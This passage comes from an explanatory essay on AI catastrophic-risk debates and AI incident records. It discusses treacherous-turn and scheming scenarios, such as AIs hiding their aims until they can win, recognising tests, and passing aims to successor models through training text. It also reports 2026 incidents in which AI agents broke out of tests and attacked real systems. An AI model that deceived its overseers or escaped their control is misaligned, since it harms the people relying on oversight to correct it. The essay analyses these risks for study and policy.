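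These cases show that a gradual process can end in an irreversible failure. They can't show how likely that is for AI, because Yudkowsky picked failures. Even Viking 1 landed safely on Mars and worked there for six years before the bad update. Yudkowsky would answer that engineers succeed at such projects when they understand their work very well, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space. That is a serious reason for pessimism, but it is separate from the argument about having only one try.

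### The treacherous turn and the missing fire alarm

The idea of an AI that waits for its opportunity is older than the book. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *treacherous turn* to the moment when such an AI, like the dishonest bookkeeper described earlier, stops behaving well. Even an AI without spite would have reason to hide its aims if people would shut it down or retrain it for revealing them, because hiding them would give it a better chance of achieving almost any aim.

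Bostrom also described how the incident record could mislead people. In one scenario, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators find that the AIs made errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. That is true of accidents caused by incompetence, but not of the danger from a competent AI with the wrong aims. Someone who judged the danger by each year's worst incident would think it was shrinking, and might feel safest just before such an AI turned against people.

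Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a different way to miss a danger, using a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Those who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people worry about looking foolish, so they check whether others are alarmed and find them trying to look calm. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave.

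Yudkowsky expects the signs that human-level AI is near to remain open to dispute, so he thinks there will never be a moment when everyone knows that everyone else agrees it's time to act. Even experts may not recognise how close they are to building it. Yudkowsky says the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before Fermi oversaw one.

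The essay is about forecasting a technology, but people can apply its argument to incidents too. People who fear a sudden catastrophe cite both this essay and Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the two have different implications for the incident record. If an AI hides its aims until it can win, as Bostrom describes, there may be very few warning signs, whereas there could be plenty if the problem is that nobody wants to be first to react.

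### A long series of Bobs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published a short reply to the book in September 2025. He agrees that AI won't be safe just because its makers mean well, and that badly aligned AI could be catastrophic. His main disagreement is that Yudkowsky and Soares see a binary where he sees a continuum.

Barak imagines a long series of Bobs, rather than one who goes from mock dictator of a town to real dictator of a country. The present ones do short coding tasks. Later ones do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager in charge of other Bobs. Eventually one might really run a town, and another a province. The catastrophe could come without warning only if all these Bobs always hid their intentions, while still making mistakes at everything else.

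This improves on the mock town because a Bob who actually runs a town has something to steal, so an honest Bob and a dishonest one should sometimes behave differently. Dishonest Bobs would need unusual aims to leave no record of misbehavior. Barak says they would have to care only about taking over the world and be willing to leave that to a later model. An AI that already controlled a fair-sized company would have to keep pretending to be honest, even though it could use the company for its own ends.

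That seems right for AIs with modest or short-term aims, such as getting a high score on a test. They gain nothing by waiting, so they should show themselves early. It is less persuasive for an AI with a large, long-term aim, which might lose everything by pursuing a small gain now.

Barak also doubts that there will be a single moment of takeover. AI systems will overtake people in cybersecurity, biology and other fields at different times, and the people defending against them will have AI too. If development is heading for disaster, he expects the harms to grow roughly exponentially first. He thinks we would have many chances to respond well, but that we could miss them all.

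He takes only one route to a sharp break seriously: *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model trains a better successor using less computing power than its own training took. In his illustration, one model takes eight months to train, the next takes four and the third takes two. He points out that this is not happening in a split second. But if the halving continued, the first four models would take 15 months and all the rest would arrive within one more. There would still be many steps, but people would have almost no time to learn from a failure at one of the later steps before the next.

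### Whether the lessons carry over

Much of the discussion under Barak's reply was about how much people can learn from failures they survive. One commenter compared learning this way to solving problems A, B and C in the hope of being ready for a separate problem D. A might be stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, B might be stopping the model from resisting changes to its goals, and D would be stopping an AI that could take over the world. Barak answered that the problems form a sequence, so researchers only have to get from each problem to the next.

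*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the same point with real models. It argues that the methods that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 only had to be good enough to make each new model a manageable step from the last, and didn't have to work on GPT-5.4 itself. A commenter there objected that this stops working when the system can adapt to its overseers' defences, because the overseers are then relying on it not to do anything drastic before they have updated those defences.

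Small steps are also less comforting once a failure is fatal. A commenter on Barak's reply described the situation as a repeated game that you can lose only once. If each new model After has a 99% chance of being aligned well enough, the chance of getting through ten of them is about 90%. Failures Before don't enter this calculation, because people can repair them, so the number of steps that come After matters a great deal.

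A critic of Yudkowsky observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions isn't in itself a reason to expect failure. Yudkowsky prefers the example of lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. The machine example fits failures that don't depend on the AI's view of its opportunities, such as a bug in its code. The loan example fits an AI that is *scheming*, meaning that it hides its aims to pursue them later, because such an AI, like a thief, would consider what it could gain before deciding how to behave.

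In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn something from weaker AIs but says they won't learn enough. The alignment researcher Sam Marks replied in the comments that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker AIs can substantially reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have with those AIs, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks concluded that the disagreement is about quantities, and that the essay hadn't changed his mind about them.

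Marks is right about that. Space probes and forts can show that learning from earlier attempts is sometimes not enough, but we can't use them to estimate how much a method tested on one AI will help with the next. A commenter on the forum essay *The Problem* estimated that an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work on near-human AIs before any were obviously superintelligent. This is only one person's judgement, but it shows how much could depend on how long mistakes remain survivable.

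### Whether a dangerous system would reveal itself

Yudkowsky's defenders say that misbehaving early would be a stupid strategy, and that the AIs they worry about won't be stupid. Barak replies that no AI has been perfect at anything so far, and that with many copies of each model and models from several companies, some should slip up.

If AIs with hidden aims had to avoid giving themselves away on 20 independent occasions, with a 90% chance of success each time, they would succeed on all 20 only 12% of the time, as in the twenty-step cyberattack described earlier. But copies of the same model are not independent. If one copy works out that it should wait, the others probably will too, and the 20 occasions may then provide little more evidence than one. Models from different companies give a better test if the companies train them differently.

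Another commenter defined X as the level of capability above which scheming AIs can reliably hide, and Y as the level above which AIs can take over. If X is far below Y, researchers can only study schemers that are too weak to hide, and these may be very different from the ones that could take over. If Y is below X, clumsy AIs will make serious attempts to take over while people can still catch them. Some researchers call such an attempt a "sinister stumble".

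Whether smaller failures come before a catastrophic one depends on the order in which AI systems acquire their skills. In an earlier forum discussion, one participant expected long-term planning to be among the last abilities to arrive, so early schemes should be short-sighted and easy to spot. Another replied that AI skills are very uneven, so a system that can't hold a conversation might still be able to carry out a sophisticated secret plan, and people who saw it fail at easy things would underestimate it.

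Even a competent schemer might act early. It might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected a more powerful model with different aims to replace it soon. Such an attempt would fail about nine times out of ten, and the failure would warn people. But the AI would have less reason to hurry if it could pass its aims on, for example by hiding traces of them in text that developers use to train the next model.

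One participant expected fairly continuous progress but thought it would still be too fast for this kind of warning. He did not expect to see an AI scheme against its company, take over a data centre, cause more trouble and only then get caught. He said that if he did expect that to happen repeatedly before any AI could really win, he would think people had several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that strength. His answer is unusually helpful because it describes an event that would count against the cliff-edge argument.

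### Fixing the symptom

Suppose a developer finds that a model lies in 5% of tests, trains it on those cases and gets the rate down to 0.1%. The developer can't tell from the lower rate whether the model has become more honest or better at recognising tests.

One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects this to be the usual pattern. He wrote that observed misbehaviour would fall towards zero and look like progress, because models are becoming more aware of their situation and companies have commercial reasons to train away whatever they can see. Another participant added that tests miss some kinds of misalignment, which could get worse while the scores improve.

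People may also see a failure clearly and tolerate it. Companies still deploy AI systems with unfair biases, knowing the problem isn't solved, because they think the systems' benefits outweigh the harm. If the benefits keep growing, people may tolerate larger failures too, until failures that would have shocked them a few years earlier seem normal.

This is a good objection to relying on warnings, but Barak could accept all of it. He predicts that failures will grow visibly, but he also says that people might not repair the underlying cause when they do. The stronger challenge to his prediction is that training might remove the visible failures and leave the hidden aims, so that no growth would be seen.

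Developers can partly test whether a repair fixed the underlying cause by checking for related failures. If they fix one kind of deception and a similar kind turns up in the next model, they probably treated only the symptom. If related failures also disappear, including in tests the developers didn't train on, that is evidence that they fixed the cause. This evidence gets weaker as models become better at recognising every kind of test.

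### Whether 9/11 had a smaller precursor

Yudkowsky had already argued about gradual change with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in late 2021. He said then that an attack in which terrorists use four large planes and kill 3,000 people doesn't have to be preceded by one in which somebody flies a small plane into a building and kills 100. He wouldn't be surprised if there had been such a smaller attack, he said, but the world's response to the two was clearly discontinuous anyway.

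One reader suggested EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 and killed 217 people, as a precursor to 9/11. US investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions, though Egypt disputed this. The death toll was about 7% of 9/11's, but the public response was far less than 7% as large. The same reader pointed out that one man was involved in the murders of both the Serbian king in 1903 and Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The king's murder led to sanctions and the withdrawal of ambassadors, while the archduke's led to a world war.

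Another reader objected that 9/11 looks unprecedented only among terrorist attacks. Pearl Harbor killed a comparable number of people, as did dozens of battles, air raids and massacres. A truck bomb had also killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993. So whether 9/11 had a smaller precursor depends on the reference class, and in 2000 it was far from obvious which one to use.

It also isn't clear that 9/11 supports the cliff-edge argument. Among attacks in which pilots deliberately crashed planes into targets, the worst earlier case one reader could find was a Second World War kamikaze attack with 389 casualties. The 9/11 death toll was nearly eight times that. A jump of this size can happen without a threshold, since under the heavy tail described earlier (with exponent a = 1), about one in eight record-breaking events would exceed the old record by at least that factor. And 9/11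 was itself a warning, since it left nearly everyone alive to respond. The same reader who mentioned Pearl Harbor thought that people overreacted to 9/11, which would be some reason for optimism about how they would respond to an AI disaster of similar size.

Neither man persuaded the other. The forum essay *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that people's intuitions about smooth and sudden change come from a lifetime of technical reasoning, so a single observation rarely changes them, and clever people can reinterpret it to fit. However, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano now gives a slow transition only a 40% chance. By "slow" he means the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economic growth doesn't measure the size of AI failures, but a faster transition would give failures less time to grow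 in public.

### What each side expects the record to show

Barak accepts that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause harm up to and including human extinction if they all turned malicious at once, and Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems. They disagree about whether AIs will be able to hide their intentions before they can overpower humans, whether those AIs will be patient and act together, and how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

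| What people might observe | If AIs hide until they can win | If failures grow first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy failures by weak systems | Expected | Expected |
| More incidents as more people use AI | Expected | Expected |
| Misbehaviour in tests falling towards zero | Expected, as AIs learn to hide | Expected only if alignment is working |
| Capable AIs caught in a series of ever more serious attempts to escape control | Unlikely | Expected if alignment is failing |
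| AIs holding real power for years with no such attempts | Expected until they can win | Expected only if alignment is working |

Only the series of increasingly serious attempts clearly separates the two columns. It would be bad news about alignment, but good news about whether people will get a warning. Seeing no such attempts would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that alignment is working or that AIs are hiding successfully.

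The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 look like the growing failures that Barak predicted. Yudkowsky can reply that people caught those agents because they were still too weak to win. One of Barak's critics had already said in 2025 that failures were growing and that companies were only patching them one at a time. Someone who holds this version of the threshold argument expects the same record of incidents as Barak does until the threshold. That person and Barak disagree about whether what people learn from the last failure they survive will be enough to prevent the first one they wouldn't survive, and no incident from before the threshold can settle that.

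It would help if each side said in advance what would change its mind. Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's. Someone more sympathetic to Yudkowsky answered that he would be impressed if developers got failures close to zero on tasks their models can already handle, so that the models almost never lied in their reasoning or deleted a user's code. He would also be impressed by a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. He admitted that probably neither would change his overall view. Another participant asked the gradualists for the least worrying event they would expect to lead to a pause in AI development.

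## The case for relying only on harms already observed

If no incident can settle whether danger begins past a threshold, governments have to act without knowing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should also act without putting a number on the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that forecasts of *existential risk*, which here mostly means human extinction, are guesses, and that guesses can't justify restricting what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold the strictest form of the view that policy should rely only on observed harms, but they have supplied the best arguments for it.

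### Three ways to support a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, to a theory, or to personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The estimate depends on who counts as similar, since drivers in the same city may have a different accident rate from drivers of the same age. For car insurance, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for unusual political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

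People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

This *reference-class problem* applies equally to people who think the risk is tiny. The argument that no technology has ever wiped us out uses past technologies as its reference class. Using encounters between more capable and less capable species instead would suggest a much higher risk.

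A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these estimates because the system is purely physical, but they know of nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain uses. That assumption is much less certain than the ones about asteroids, and even if it's right, we still wouldn't know whether people would stay in control.

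The remaining way to estimate the risk is to rely on people's judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

A forecaster's track record may not show whether to trust them about very unlikely events. One thought experiment compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and their average scores are almost identical. If each forecasts a separate set of events, it would take about a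 hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Few forecasters will ever answer that many questions about rare events, so this kind of error is hard to detect in practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it undetectable.

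They also suspect that the estimates are too high. One of the scoring rules gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, so one who is unsure whether the chance is 0.01% or 1% has a reason to lean upwards. But they note in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the average of one's range, which is about 0.5% if the two figures seem equally likely. The average is also the right number to use for a decision about expected harm.

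Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such probabilities in principle, but they argue that those for AI catastrophe have too little support to justify a government in overriding people who reasonably disagree.

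### Slow adoption and the choice of past cases

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more positive reason to judge AI by experience. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they allow for enormous effects. They expect those effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, people still have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only once they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

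Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think caution is a major reason, and give the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during development it was partly "predicting" sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

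If this caution holds, an AI system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. The harms would then appear while still small, much as Barak expects.

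The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that tools for predicting sepsis and reoffending are the wrong past cases to use. It says these tools were the centre of the debate in the 2010s because AI then had few other uses. A hospital had to buy such a tool, install it and train its staff, but language models spread without those steps. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also says the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and it is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

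The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor say it took over two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand their trials. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may have come from how much data AI needs to learn, which could fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that using a tool is not the same as depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. For catastrophic risk, though, average adoption is the wrong measure. If one company gave a very capable system too much freedom, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals still using methods from the 1990s, would do little to reduce the danger. *AI is Not Normal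 Technology* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but not that this makes AI a normal technology.

### A policy that needs no estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than in forecasting catastrophe. Their proposals include early warning systems, a duty to report incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and better defences for hospitals and power grids. Laboratories that make DNA to order could also screen orders for dangerous sequences. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion essay, recommends this adaptability over "the false comfort of prediction".

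Relying only on harms already observed is a strong proposal because people can support the same measure whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% or 50%. Better defences for a power grid, for example, are worth having even if AI never threatens it, because human hackers already do.

Difficulties begin with measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If p is the chance of that catastrophe without the rule, the expected benefit is

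p × 0.5 × $100 trillion,

which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not it ever writes down a number. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the break-even point would be 2%.

The same calculation shows when disagreement between forecasters matters. The cheaper rule is worth adopting whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, so the disagreement doesn't affect that decision. The expensive rule is worth adopting at 3% but not at 0.38%.

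In a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, the writer Scott Alexander named the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. He gave the example of an enormous alien starship heading for Earth, where having no idea what the aliens wanted would hardly be a reason to relax.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in that form, since they never say everything will be fine. They would also object to the calculation above, because nobody knows that the rule would halve the risk. A rule that left powerful AI in the hands of a few companies might increase it, for example if every important service then depended on the same flawed model. That's a fair objection, but they wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways".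 If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it.

*AI as Normal Technology* shows a limit of this method. It divides resilience measures into four groups and says that three of them will help whatever happens. Measures in the remaining group, such as encouraging the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, cautiously. That may be the right choice, but it makes sense only if they think uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, which requires at least a rough estimate of how likely it is.

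People who would rely only on observed harms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. The researcher Katja Grace puts it on the other side in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Grace says the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule next to the harm from regulating it too little, and that society could easily restart development after a pause. Grace compares the worry about overregulation to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million won't accept this comparison, because it assumes the person really is on fire. Grace's position therefore also depends on a probability.

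### How the incidents of 2026 changed their view

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" in slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*. Earlier in 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Kapoor argued for resilience over restrictions on which models companies may release. They allowed for acting before harm occurs, but said it needs a stronger justification.

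After the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model.

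The last of these matters most for the argument from slow adoption. In 2025 they had written that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so the speed of progress in the laboratory was not directly relevant. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and no customer had adopted them or regulator approved them for anything important. Caution at hospitals and airlines can't prevent harm that a system does before they adopt it.

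They think their expectation of continuity has held up. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This supports the idea that failures appear while they are small, though the evidence comes only from agents that somebody caught.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) drew an even less alarming conclusion from that summer. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, they reject the language of rebellion but agree that AI systems pose risks. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that AI agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread, and they are asking governments to act urgently on this harm even though it has mostly not happened yet.

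### Harms that AI is doing now

Another argument for the observed-harm view is about priorities. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that concern about extinction distracts people from damage they can already see. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan argued on the website fast.ai in 2023 that more urgent risks deserve more weight, partly because we can reduce them now without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance.

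The case for relying only on observed harms is persuasive when time and money are scarce. When software misses a patient's sepsis, the person harmed can be identified, and the hospital can test the software or stop using it. Nobody can identify a person killed by a superintelligent AI, and researchers don't agree on what would prevent such deaths. *AI as Normal Technology* also includes large, diffuse harms, such as discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses in particular occupations, and says these matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology.

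The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms, in survey experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured opinion, so they can't show whether a parliament that spends a month debating extinction has less time to address discrimination. Some competition of that kind seems likely, but outside inspection of AI companies and a duty to report incidents would help with both immediate harms and catastrophic risk.

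Even if the distraction were severe, that would not be evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. A town council might be spending too much on flood defences and too little on its schools, but that wouldn't show that the river is unlikely to flood. So the priorities argument can support spending less on a risk whose size we already roughly know, but it can't show that the risk is small.

### Models that people once called dangerous

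People also point to past warnings about harms that didn't appear. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while withholding the full version. OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abusive posts in bulk. This was more modest than the claim many people remember, that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

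The worry about GPT-2 itself was probably excessive, but OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe. People did misuse later models in the ways it had listed. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its models, though this apparently did not help them reach many more people.

Later warnings were often about systems that didn't exist yet. The open letter of March 2023 called for companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It contained no prediction that GPT-4 itself would cause a disaster. Earlier safe releases don't refute a warning about stronger models, though they are evidence against predictions that those releases would end in disaster.

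A run of safe releases is much stronger evidence against people who were sure of disaster than against people who thought it unlikely but possible. Suppose experts warn before each of ten releases that there is a 5% chance of serious harm. If they are right and the releases are independent, there is still about a 60% chance that none of the ten causes serious harm. If they had said 50% each time and been right, that chance would be about 0.1%.

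Precautions make the record of harms harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against people using the model to help make biological and other weapons. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule that out. If nobody has used the model to make a weapon, that might be because it was never capable enough or because the safeguards worked.

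The history of other technologies gives the false-alarm argument more support. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Much of that benefit would have been lost if the government had treated its fear as proof.

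But the same essay mentions worries that came true. Attackers used dynamite for terrorism. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and for a while there was no good defense. People recovered from all of this, which is a good reason to expect them to recover from AI harms of similar size, but it is much weaker evidence about a harm that would leave them unable to recover.

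### The best-measured evidence and the only admissible evidence

People who favour the observed-harm view often conflate the claim that observed harms are the best-measured evidence about the dangers of AI with the claim that they are the only evidence anyone should act on.

The first claim is mostly right. When a self-driving car injures someone, investigators can usually find out what happened and which company was responsible. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that this has rewarded careful companies. Waymo, which had a strong safety record, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, even though billions of people have used them for years. The public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't notice or don't think worth covering.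 Observed harm is often easier to measure than possible harm, but it may not have been measured well.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own case depends on rejecting it. They expect AI to spread slowly in medicine partly because the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices and can demand evidence that a new device is safe before doctors use it on patients. If the agency could demand that evidence only after a device had hurt someone, much of the caution they rely on would disappear.

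Waiting also assumes that the evidence will arrive while it is still useful. The full title of Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, contradicts this. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A sceptic can reasonably reject that estimate, but rejecting the worry about timing requires some reason to think that a survivable failure will come first, and a list of past harms doesn't provide one.

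Plenty of evidence also falls between observed harm and pure speculation. The break-in at Hugging Face did relatively little damage, but it showed that AI agents could get out of a test and attack a real company. Someone who counted only the damage would have to ignore what the break-in showed, which is more important.

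## The record of AI incidents and how its worst case has changed

Anyone who judges AI by its worst incident needs a list of incidents to choose from. Most research uses a few public collections, which have different criteria for including incidents.

### How an event gets on the list

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review it before it becomes an entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident, which begins "an alleged harm or near harm event", so entries can include accusations and near misses. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses the stricter definition described earlier, which requires actual harm. It also finds news stories automatically, so one widely covered event can become many entries.

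The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity scores to the AIID's reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. The largest group was 567 incidents in which people had used AI maliciously. Another 314 came from failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves.

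The tracker scores each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Top scores are rare. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents scored 1 and only 10 scored 5. The scores only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and adding up scores can't show whether five minor incidents are as bad as one severe one.

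Incident totals depend heavily on the collection. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) took 2,034 incidents from a fourth collection, AIAAIC, which also covers controversies. That is over 500 more than the MIT tracker holds, even though they go back only to May 2023 and the tracker includes events from 2015.

Legal definitions are narrower still. Under California's law on the most advanced models, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. So a break-in that injures nobody might appear in the AIID without anyone having to report it to the state. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to a similar gap in Europe, where reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that break-in.

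### What the collections miss and what they inflate

According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), incident collections built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harms. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose their failures.

Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. Anthropic didn't find this out until August, so one of the most serious incidents of its kind was missing from every list for about seven months. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no other incident as bad.

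Errors in the other direction are common too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by hand. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the decision as wrong, although nobody knew whether it was.

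Mengesha and colleagues show that a raw count of database entries can differ greatly from the number of actual cases. They searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, the count was one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. In the AIID, the count rose from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users or chatbots.

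Even a perfectly clean count would depend on how readily people report incidents and, as explained earlier, on how much they use AI.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety researchers account for growing traffic by counting deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build a similar measure for AI. Their incident index averages four series: AIID entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures on matters such as banned accounts and illegal content. Their usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series is measured relative to its 2023 level where the data go back that far.

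By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gives a figure between 11% and 31%. Trout and colleagues also left out two series at a time, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 versions they tested. In the exception, only the companies' own figures remained in the incident index, and most of those had no data for 2023.

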